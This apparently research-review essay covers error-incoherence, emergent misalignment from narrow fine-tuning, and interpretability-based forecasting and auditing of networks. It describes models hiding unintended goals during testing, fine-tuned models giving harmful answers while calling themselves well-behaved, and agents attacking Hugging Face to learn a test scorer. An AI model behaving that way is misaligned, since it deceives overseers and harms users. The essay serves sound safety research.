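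*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, criticizes the study's abstract for its emphasis on larger models being less coherent. The post argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. For example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions given to the Gemma3 models. A co-author of the study replied that the relationship with size is complex, but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, and that the link with task length is far more robust. Both sides agree that the results on size are mixed, so these results are weak grounds for predicting what larger models will do.

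### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

The researchers also built an artificial test of whether a network learns the right goal before it can pursue that goal reliably. They used a function of four numbers whose graph is a smooth valley:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The lowest point is at *b*, and the matrix *A* makes the valley 50 times steeper in one direction than in another. An ordinary program started from 20,000 random points and moved downhill in small steps of fixed length. Transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights learned to predict each step, written as a string of digits. In the test, each network started from 4,096 new points and took 2,048 steps, each from where its own previous step had ended.

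Bias here measures how far the final points lie from *b* on average, and variance measures how widely they scatter. Error-incoherence rose over the steps for every network. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps.

The LessWrong post objects that the small networks did not have a wrong goal, but missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it. This seems right about what bias means in the experiment. Every training example led towards the same point, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a different goal, whereas the CoinRun agent's training levels fitted at least two goals. The networks also always wrote the most likely digit, so the scatter came from different starting points and not from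 repeated attempts at one problem.

One author defended the extrapolation by pointing out that regular trends in the error of small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and considers such measurements a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. That may be so, but this trend comes from one function and networks thousands of times smaller than the language models in the study.

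### Averaging several answers

Averaging a model's answers reduces inconsistent errors, as a majority vote among several networks does. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

In the four-option example, averaging 32 answers from the model that guesses would cut its variance from 0.75 to about 0.02 but leave its bias² at 0.75. Its total error would fall from 1.5 to about 0.77. Nearly all of the remaining error would be bias, so its error-incoherence would fall from 0.5 to about 0.03.

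Averaging also requires several attempts from the same starting position. A model that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't go back and try again. The researchers expect variance to build up over a series of such actions unless something corrects it.

### What the share leaves out

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise while total error falls. If bias² drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and variance drops from 0.5 to 0.15, error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although total error falls by 80 per cent. The LessWrong post gives an extreme case, with tiny variance and even tinier bias, and raises the question of why this should reassure anyone that a model won't pursue harmful goals. One author replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal would at least vary between copies of the model and over time. This is a reason to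 prefer variance to the same amount of bias, but the harm also depends on the total error and on what each error does, since a model that rarely and randomly deletes a database may do more damage than one that always misspells a name.

The measure's name also caused confusion. The researchers first called it "incoherence", and critics pointed out that most readers would take this to mean muddled reasoning or an inability to stick to a plan. One author agreed, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. In the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues, the term refers only to the share of error that comes from variance.

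Error-incoherence does not measure how surprising a model's behaviour will be on novel inputs. An adder that drops every carry has an error-incoherence of 0, yet its first wrong answer would surprise anyone who had tested it only on sums without carries. A model that guesses at random among four options is as inconsistent as possible, but we can easily predict that it will be wrong about 75 per cent of the time. The study didn't separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, so it can't show whether novelty makes errors more or less consistent.

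Calculating bias also requires a known right answer. For open-ended versions of the safety questions, the researchers could only measure how much the answers differed from one another. For multiple-choice questions, they assumed the answer key was correct, so an error in it would make a model that consistently gives the true answer look biased. In some tasks, such as rock-paper-scissors, a good player should vary, because a predictable player loses.

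The hardest case is a model that hides an unintended goal during testing. According to the LessWrong post, the study rules out this possibility by assumption. One author disagreed, because such a model would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted, which the formula would count as bias. This is correct if the measurements include occasions when the model acts on its goal. But if the model behaves well throughout the test, its remaining errors could all be ordinary slips, in which case its error-incoherence would be high.

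A similar gap exists when developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal. Hägele and colleagues believe this was not a serious problem in their tasks, but they worry that in other settings it could cause most of the remaining errors, because more capable models would make fewer errors of every other kind.

They also didn't examine the models' internals, and general algorithms and heuristic ensembles can each produce both consistent and inconsistent errors. The adder without carries follows one short procedure and repeats its mistakes exactly. A model that follows the correct procedure but randomly slips at some carries, as *AI-rithmetic* suggests some large models do, would make inconsistent mistakes. A heuristic ensemble gives the same wrong answer every time if that answer's logit is far above the rest, but it alternates between two answers if their logits are nearly equal. An evaluator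 therefore can't use error-incoherence to determine which kind of mechanism a model uses.

The researchers' general argument for expecting inconsistency is that very few of all possible systems consistently optimize anything. The post responds that very few possible systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. One author accepted the comparison and said that this was the point, since developers have to work for almost every useful property. The argument therefore doesn't establish which property training will produce first.

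Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But agents can also stick to an unintended aim through a long task. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and outside investigators concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how a test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

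### Narrow training that changes many answers

Research on emergent misalignment also suggests that some failures have a systematic cause. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took language models that normally behave well and trained them further on only about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

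A model that had learned only a local rule, such as "add a security hole when someone asks for code", would have answered the other questions as before. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same kind of insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the harmful answers then disappeared, so the code alone did not cause them.

The harmful answers appeared only some of the time. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that they made up 20 per cent of the original study's answers to eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

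A systematic change in a model can therefore look mostly like inconsistency. Suppose fine-tuning causes a model to give harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. If every question has a 20 per cent chance of a harmful answer, error-incoherence is 0.8 by the formula above. If the model instead always gives harmful answers to the same fifth of the questions and never to the rest, error-incoherence is 0.

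In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful example, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They then asked each copy 350 questions, ten times per question. The copy trained on insecure code answered 65 per cent of the questions harmfully at least once, and the other five did so for 87 to 97 per cent. Every copy had a lower rate when the researchers counted only one attempt per question.

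If each attempt had the same independent chance of a harmful answer, a chance of about 10 per cent would produce the 65 per cent figure. A tester who asked all 350 questions once would then see about 35 harmful answers, enough to reveal the problem but not to identify most of the questions that can trigger it.

Asking the models about themselves was an unreliable alternative. Weckauff and colleagues gave each copy descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more. The copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the harmful one in at least 96 per cent of trials. The other half, trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice, chose the well-behaved one every time, even though they gave harmful answers.

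Fine-tuning can also make a model less consistent while it shifts the model's average answer. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four large models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. GPT-4.1's score for good behaviour, out of 100, fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after the insecure code but was 93.6 after the secure code. Each model also answered a questionnaire about morality ten times as each of 100 characters. A measure of how repeatable these answers were fell by an average of 75 per cent after the insecure code and 60 per cent after the secure code, so most of the instability came with fine-tuning in general.

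When answers varied, they usually moved by one point on a six-point scale after training on secure code, but more often by two or more after training on insecure code. None of the four models showed a clear loss of general knowledge, so the harmful answers don't seem to be part of a wider loss of ability.

One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples makes them more likely to answer as an unpleasant one. Unlike the measurements of error-incoherence, this explanation includes testable claims about a model's internals. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers after an instruction describing either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how its internal values differed. When he blocked these differences throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of harmful answers fell from 27.7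 per cent to zero. Blocking a random set of values of the same size had no effect. Adding the differences to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4 per cent harmful answers.

These results suggest that many of the harmful answers share a cause that existed in the model before fine-tuning. But blocking that cause also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so the experiment did not separate the broad change from the narrow one. Nadaf's model also did not show the original contrast, giving harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational version.

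Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four models. They identified internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation that grew stronger during harmful fine-tuning. Changing the strength of single features made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with harmful content reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on human-written documents with the same content did not. The subject of the training data is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will become misaligned.

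Further training can also make the problem harder to find. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, who tried several remedies, including diluting the harmful examples with harmless ones and fine-tuning the model on good examples afterwards. The models then did well on general tests but still gave harmful answers to prompts resembling the original harmful examples. To catch this, an evaluator would need to know what those examples looked like.

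## Can a network's internals forecast its behaviour on unseen inputs?

An evaluator who can't guess which inputs will cause trouble could examine the network's internals instead. If these revealed which rule the network follows, the evaluator could work out what it will do on untried inputs. The maze experiments came close to this kind of forecast. A short program matched one network on 98.8 per cent of mazes, but the researchers had recognized the algorithm mainly from the network's outputs.

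*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes using such forecasts to test explanations of networks. Researchers often check an explanation only on the kinds of input that suggested it, so they can mistake a coincidence for a mechanism. An explanation that identifies a real mechanism should also predict behaviour on new inputs where the mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts fail.

### Counting or nesting

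In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

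| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `((()` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Testing on novel strings |

The last string breaks the nesting rule at its third bracket, by which point it has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, random seeds and weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights unless they help to reduce errors. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the two familiar types. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings of the third type. A network that follows the counting rule accepts all of these, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

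Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every novel string and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them. The researchers plotted the networks by their answers and saw a cluster for each rule and a smaller third cluster. They conclude that networks tend to follow one rule or another rather than a blend. This conclusion fits the one-layer networks better than the deeper ones. Of the 90 networks with three layers, 20 rejected fewer than 10 per cent of the novel strings, 13 rejected at least 90 per cent, and 57 fell in between.

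### A forecast from attention patterns

These networks give their answer at the end of the string, where each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separates positions that violate the nesting rule from those that don't. In the familiar string `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. A head separates the two kinds if it gives both violations more attention than either of the first two positions, or if it gives both less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

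Networks with at least one hierarchical head were forecast to reject most of the novel strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head did so. The forecast missed about a third of the networks that rejected most of the novel strings, because they had no hierarchical head. The one-layer networks had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

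Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on networks they had set aside. They scored the forecasts with AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen network from the nesting cluster above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Basis of the forecast | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
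| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Number of layers and heads, and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings gave better forecasts than the hierarchical heads for networks built like ones the researchers had already tested. The heads became useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, but even then the forecast misranked about a quarter of the pairs.

A second experiment used 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so moving either to the front gives the same question. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the two rules give different questions:

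- Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"
- Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

Some models had an early attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. The researchers forecast that these models would usually move the main auxiliary in new sentences too. The forecast was right for 76 per cent of these models, and it identified 85 per cent of all the models that usually moved the main auxiliary.

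In both experiments, the researchers knew the competing rules in advance and had inputs that distinguish them. An evaluator in that position could run the network on those inputs instead of examining its internals. Forecasts from internals would be most valuable when nobody knows the competing rules, but then it is much harder to know which attention patterns to look for.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

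An attention head can indicate that a network follows a rule even if the head doesn't help the network follow it. Li and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is at a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions.

To find out what these heads contribute, the researchers made every head in a network spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the novel strings, as expected if those heads help to apply the nesting rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

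This result depends on sorting the heads by what they do on novel strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on novel ones. When the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing the attention patterns of either kind of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. An evaluator who had only familiar strings could therefore use the heads to forecast the rule, but could not reliably tell which heads would work against it.

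In the experiment with questions, switching off the predictive heads made almost no difference to the models' answers on familiar or new sentences.

The effect of ablation on familiar inputs also poorly predicted its effect on novel ones. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but substantially changed the answers to novel strings. Across the networks, the two effects correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on novel ones. An evaluator who removes a component and sees no change in an ordinary test therefore can't conclude that the component will be unimportant in use.

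### A heuristic visible only on novel strings

The third cluster contained 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. These networks accepted a novel string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it if it began with a closing one. On familiar strings, this first-symbol heuristic alone would be about 75 per cent accurate, because it accepts every properly nested string but also about half of the unbalanced ones. The networks scored at least 99 per cent on those strings, so they must also use something else.

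Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from an earlier stage of training and that the network has learned to suppress it on familiar strings only. Some evidence supports this:

- One-layer networks that ended up counting often went through a stage where their accuracy on novel strings matched that of the heuristic.
- All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded weights, ended up counting.

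A simpler possibility is that the network accepts a string only if its counts are equal and it begins with an opening bracket. This rule gives the right answer for every familiar string, because properly nested strings meet both conditions and the others have unequal counts. The novel strings all have equal counts, so only the first bracket would affect the answer. On this account, the network always uses the first-bracket heuristic, which never changes its answer to a familiar string. Researchers would have to trace the mechanism in the weights to decide between the two explanations.

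Under either explanation, the network's accuracy on familiar strings doesn't reveal the heuristic. Li and colleagues only tested forecasts of whether networks would follow the nesting rule, so it is unclear whether the internals would have revealed the heuristic either. The absence of hierarchical heads correctly indicates that a one-layer network won't follow the nesting rule, but it doesn't show whether the network is one of the 18 with the heuristic or one of those that count.

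### Forecasting whether a single answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, forecast whether individual answers would be right. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the model whose arithmetic Nikankin and colleagues examined, on five tasks:

- picking out the name that occurs only once in a sentence;
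- deciding whether a price lies between two limits;
- naming the country a city is in;
- answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU;
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

The inputs for each task were changed in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. Across the tasks, these changes included using a different currency symbol, adding typing errors, and labelling the options "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B. They lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

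The researchers proposed two forecasting methods, both based on a mechanism identified in earlier work. In the city task, the model represents the country in a known part of its internal values before answering. The first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model used that part to answer a new question, such as when it answers "Japan" to an unusually worded question about Kyoto.

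1. Copy the values that normally represent the country.
2. Run the model on a familiar question that it answers correctly, such as one about Lima, and insert the copied values.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Peru" to "Japan".
4. Repeat this with other familiar questions. The more often the answer becomes "Japan", the more likely the original answer is to be right.

If the model had instead copied "Japan" from an example elsewhere in the prompt, the inserted values would probably not reproduce it. The method requires neither examples of wrong answers nor the right answer to the new question. But it detects departures from the usual mechanism, so it could miss mistakes that mechanism produces. For example, if the model had learned that Kyoto is in China, the inserted values might produce "China" every time.

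The second method, value probing, takes less computation. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar questions to identify the country from the same internal values. They apply it to the new question and use the probability it gives the most likely country as the forecast. A low probability can mean the values lie between two countries or far from all of them.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They measured each method's AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, though the researchers don't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Value probing was only occasionally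 competitive.

One earlier method measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The table compares the best version of this method with counterfactual simulation in five of the settings.

| Change to the input | Model's confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Worked examples about cities in Suriname | 0.74 | 0.93 |
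| Extra option saying that A is correct | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passage | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence became less informative as the changes reduced its accuracy more. When the worked examples were about cities in Vietnam, accuracy hardly fell, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. When the examples were about Suriname, the model made many more mistakes, and confidence scored only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

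The main limitation is that someone has to identify a mechanism first. The known mechanism for MMLU only covers how the model selects one of the listed options, not how it answers questions about law or algebra, and counterfactual simulation had little advantage on that benchmark. Both methods also need the new question, because they use the model's internal values on it. They could flag doubtful answers while a model is in use, or estimate its accuracy on a sample of new questions without an answer key, but an evaluator can't use them to decide which kinds of question to collect.

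### Predicting an input that fools a model

An explanation of a network's internals can sometimes suggest an input that will make the network fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. If the limit is 50 characters and a line already has 42, a space and "tin" will fit, but a space and "aluminum" won't. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to compute the character count.

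Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters the line has so far. They multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Other heads compare this count with the width of previous lines, and later components compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. The model adapted to every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. The procedure is therefore general, at least over this range, although parts of it rely on rough estimates.

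The researchers then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to the characters @@ instead. These characters appear in records of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from them. The researchers suspected that @@ would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such role.

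They inserted @@ into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the lines. As they had predicted, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. For comparison, they tried 180 two-character sequences. Most moderately changed the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few sequences, most of them related to code, had a much larger effect. The more the heads attended to a sequence, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction.

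This is strong evidence that the explanation identified a real weakness, which an ordinary test on prose would probably have missed. But the researchers found the other disruptive sequences by trying them, and the comparison used only one passage. The experiment shows that knowing a mechanism can guide a search for failures, but not how many other failures the search would miss.

### A failure that did not happen

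Knowing a mechanism can also lead to a wrong forecast. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the 2019 language model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task, which researchers generally describe as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the text so far.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
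3. Output the name that remains.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" before the last part of the prompt. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm discards both and has nothing left to output. In another version, they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, it should answer "John".

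The model still preferred "Mary" in both versions. The table converts the average difference between the two names' logits into a probability for "Mary", counting only the two names.

| Prompt | Algorithm's answer | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | Mary | 97% | 96% |
| Both names twice | None | 89% | 94% |
| Mary three times, John twice | None or John | 77% | 96% |

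Repeating Mary's name does make the task harder for the model, but by much less than the algorithm predicts. Running the circuit by itself leads to an underestimate of the difficulty, because the circuit does better on the new prompts than the whole model does.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way they had isolated it. They had replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, which left only the path from the second "John" into the heads that detect repeated names. So the circuit always suppressed "John", even when "Mary" was repeated too. In the whole model, the second "Mary" also sends a signal to these heads, which makes the right answer less likely.

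The researchers then looked for the circuits the model used on the longer prompts. It reused all 26 components of the original circuit, with 10 extra connections when both names occurred twice and 20 when Mary occurred three times. The model also did better when the right answer was the first name in the prompt, apparently because one early head mostly responds to whichever name comes first. The three-step algorithm leaves this out. Although the model still used the same components, the forecast failed because the description was incomplete.

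*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should also test circuits on questions the model gets wrong. If a circuit gives the right answer where the model fails, it can't by itself explain the failure. The argument applies to the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, which Nikankin and colleagues tested only on questions the model gets right.

The circuit researchers find can also depend on their choice of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changes the circuits found by one common search method. Features may carry over better to new inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an archived version of a 2024 Anthropic paper, reports that features identified using only text also responded to images of the same concepts. The paper calls these observations very preliminary and warns against reading too much into them.

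### Are rule-like networks easier to forecast?

Some evidence suggests that forecasts work better when a network follows a general rule. Successful forecasts include those based on the nesting rule and on a line-counting procedure that works at many widths. Huang and colleagues also report that methods based on a known mechanism have the greatest advantage on tasks that require working something out, such as comparing prices. They found that the model's own confidence was often a good guide on tasks that mainly require memorized facts.

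However, a model can perform a task that requires memory without relying on a heuristic ensemble. It can store thousands of separate facts about cities but retrieve them all through one regular mechanism. This may be why counterfactual simulation worked so well on the city task, even though the answers follow no rule.

A short description doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. The algorithm for identifying names takes three lines to write, yet it gave the wrong forecast when both names were repeated. The first-symbol heuristic is even shorter, and someone who knew about it could predict nearly every answer that those 18 networks gave to the novel strings. But such a heuristic is hard to discover when it never affects a network's answers to familiar inputs.

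An attempt to predict Llama3-8B's arithmetic errors by counting its rules failed, which suggests that a heuristic ensemble with many interacting rules would probably be harder to forecast than any of these.

The choice of examples may exaggerate the advantage of rule-like networks. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. This is sensible for understanding mechanisms, but it means that published successes come disproportionately from regular cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

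None of these studies directly compares forecasts for general algorithms and heuristic ensembles on the same task. The bracket networks would be a good place to start because some count, some mostly follow the nesting rule and many fall between the two. Researchers could predict each network's answer to every novel string using only its internals on familiar strings, then compare the forecasts' error rates across the three groups. If the networks in between were much harder to forecast, that would be direct evidence that less rule-like behaviour is harder to predict from a network's internals. Researchers would still have to trace those networks' mechanisms to find out whether they are heuristic ensembles.

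## Which kind is harder to audit before deployment?

People audit a network before deployment to establish how it will behave in use. A complete audit would have four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that produces the network's outputs.
2. Check that the weights follow this mechanism.
3. Find the inputs on which it stops giving the right output.
4. Check what the network aims at, if it pursues a goal.

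Auditors of large models often skip the first two steps and rely on tests. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately, on different networks, so comparing general algorithms with heuristic ensembles requires combining several kinds of evidence.

### Identifying the mechanism in very small networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to predict what networks do, has tried to explain some tiny networks completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents networks that learned simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. In one task, the network reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest.

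In a list of two numbers, the second largest is simply the smaller one. A network with 10 weights gets this wrong about once in 13,000 attempts, and ARC traced the errors to the weights. The network's choice depends on whether the following quantity is positive or negative:

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Here x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers, while a₀ and a₁ are positive values that depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four of the regions, these values always lead to the right answer. The other two regions contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers. The network would always be right there only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network can therefore fail only on numbers that differ by less than about 0.05 per cent, such as 1.0000 and 1.0003. ARC found both the error rate and the inputs that cause the errors with a handful of calculations, while random testing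 would have needed tens of thousands of attempts to estimate the rate as accurately.

ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, which handles lists of three numbers. It does not yet understand a network with 432 weights as well. That network handles lists of ten and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of the network's 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to be interpreted this way.

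ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. So a small network can carry out a readable procedure for the task, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to that procedure. The trained network may follow a rough version of it or a collection of partial rules. An auditor might therefore be unable to tell which kind of mechanism a network uses, even one with only 432 weights.

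ARC considers an explanation useful if it leads to an estimate of the network's accuracy at least as good as random testing would give for the same amount of computation. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on these networks, Hilton (2026) still describes this target as surprisingly difficult.

The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes possible explanations as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use them in calculations. This could help with heuristic ensembles, because a program can keep track of thousands of rules and exceptions that nobody could hold in mind. But for trained networks of any size, this approach is still a research plan.

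The mechanisms that researchers have identified most completely, such as the one for modular addition, are regular procedures, while the arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B had many unlisted exceptions. But auditors can also miss a short rule, such as the first-symbol heuristic.

### Proving that the weights follow the mechanism

Once an auditor has a description of the mechanism, a mathematical proof can establish how closely the weights follow it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for 151 small transformers that output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any knowledge of how it works, and the average across the networks is 99.92 per cent. But this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and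 adding a fifth number to each list would multiply the number of possible lists by 64.

Each network's only attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Lists like 41, 40, 40, 40 are therefore among the hardest, because the largest number gets only 53 per cent of the attention. An auditor who knows the mechanism can test such lists directly, while a random sample would rarely include them.

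The same knowledge shortens the proof. The head's output is a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain simpler lists must also be right on the lists that mix them. To confirm that it answers 50, 20, 30, 10 correctly, an auditor can check just the lists that combine 50 and a final 10 with only 20s or only 30s. Further simplifications make the proof even shorter but weaken its guarantee.

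| What the proof assumes about the mechanism | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it checks every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simple lists settle the mixed ones | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Numbers far below the largest can be treated together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a crude allowance for errors in one minor component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

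All four rows describe the same networks, so the guarantee falls only because the shorter proofs establish less. The minor component in the last row is a connection that bypasses the attention head and has a negligible effect on the answers, but a proof has to allow for the worst that any unexplained part could do. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs usually total around 10, but a proof that doesn't explain how they combine has to allow for a total of 100.

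A guarantee about a network has to allow for errors, and this allowance can multiply as the errors pass through further calculations. When researchers separately simplified several of the matrices behind the attention scores, the allowance became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up, so unexplained noise is a problem even for general algorithms.

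The problem would probably be worse for heuristic ensembles, because each rule has its own exceptions, and a proof would have to check every exception or assume the worst about it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate causal explanations obtained by any other method, so an auditor could try a compact proof on a heuristic ensemble. But the experiments on finding the largest number cover only a single regular mechanism, so they don't directly compare heuristic ensembles with general algorithms.

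A proof also covers only the inputs in its statement, which here are lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. It requires a formal definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest number in a list but not for giving good medical advice.

### What a clean test record guarantees

Without a known mechanism, an auditor can still test a network on a random sample of inputs. If the network fails on a share *p* of all inputs, the probability that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

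(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1 per cent, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

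This limit is the same for both kinds of mechanism, because the calculation uses only the network's outputs. It applies only to inputs like those in the tests. In CoinRun, 3,000 perfect runs with the coin at the end of the level would not show how the agent behaves when the coin is elsewhere.

### Testing combinations of rules

Heuristic ensembles seem much harder to cover with tests than general algorithms. If 20 rules can each fire or not, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and 3,000 tests can include at most 0.3 per cent of them. A failure may require one particular combination, such as two rules not firing while a third supports a wrong answer.

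However, a few combinations may account for most inputs. Suppose all 20 rules should fire on every input, and each does so 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least 18 of them then fire on 92 per cent of inputs, which can happen in only 211 ways. A few thousand tests would include most of these combinations. The untested combinations would each be rare, but together they could still cause many failures in a million uses.

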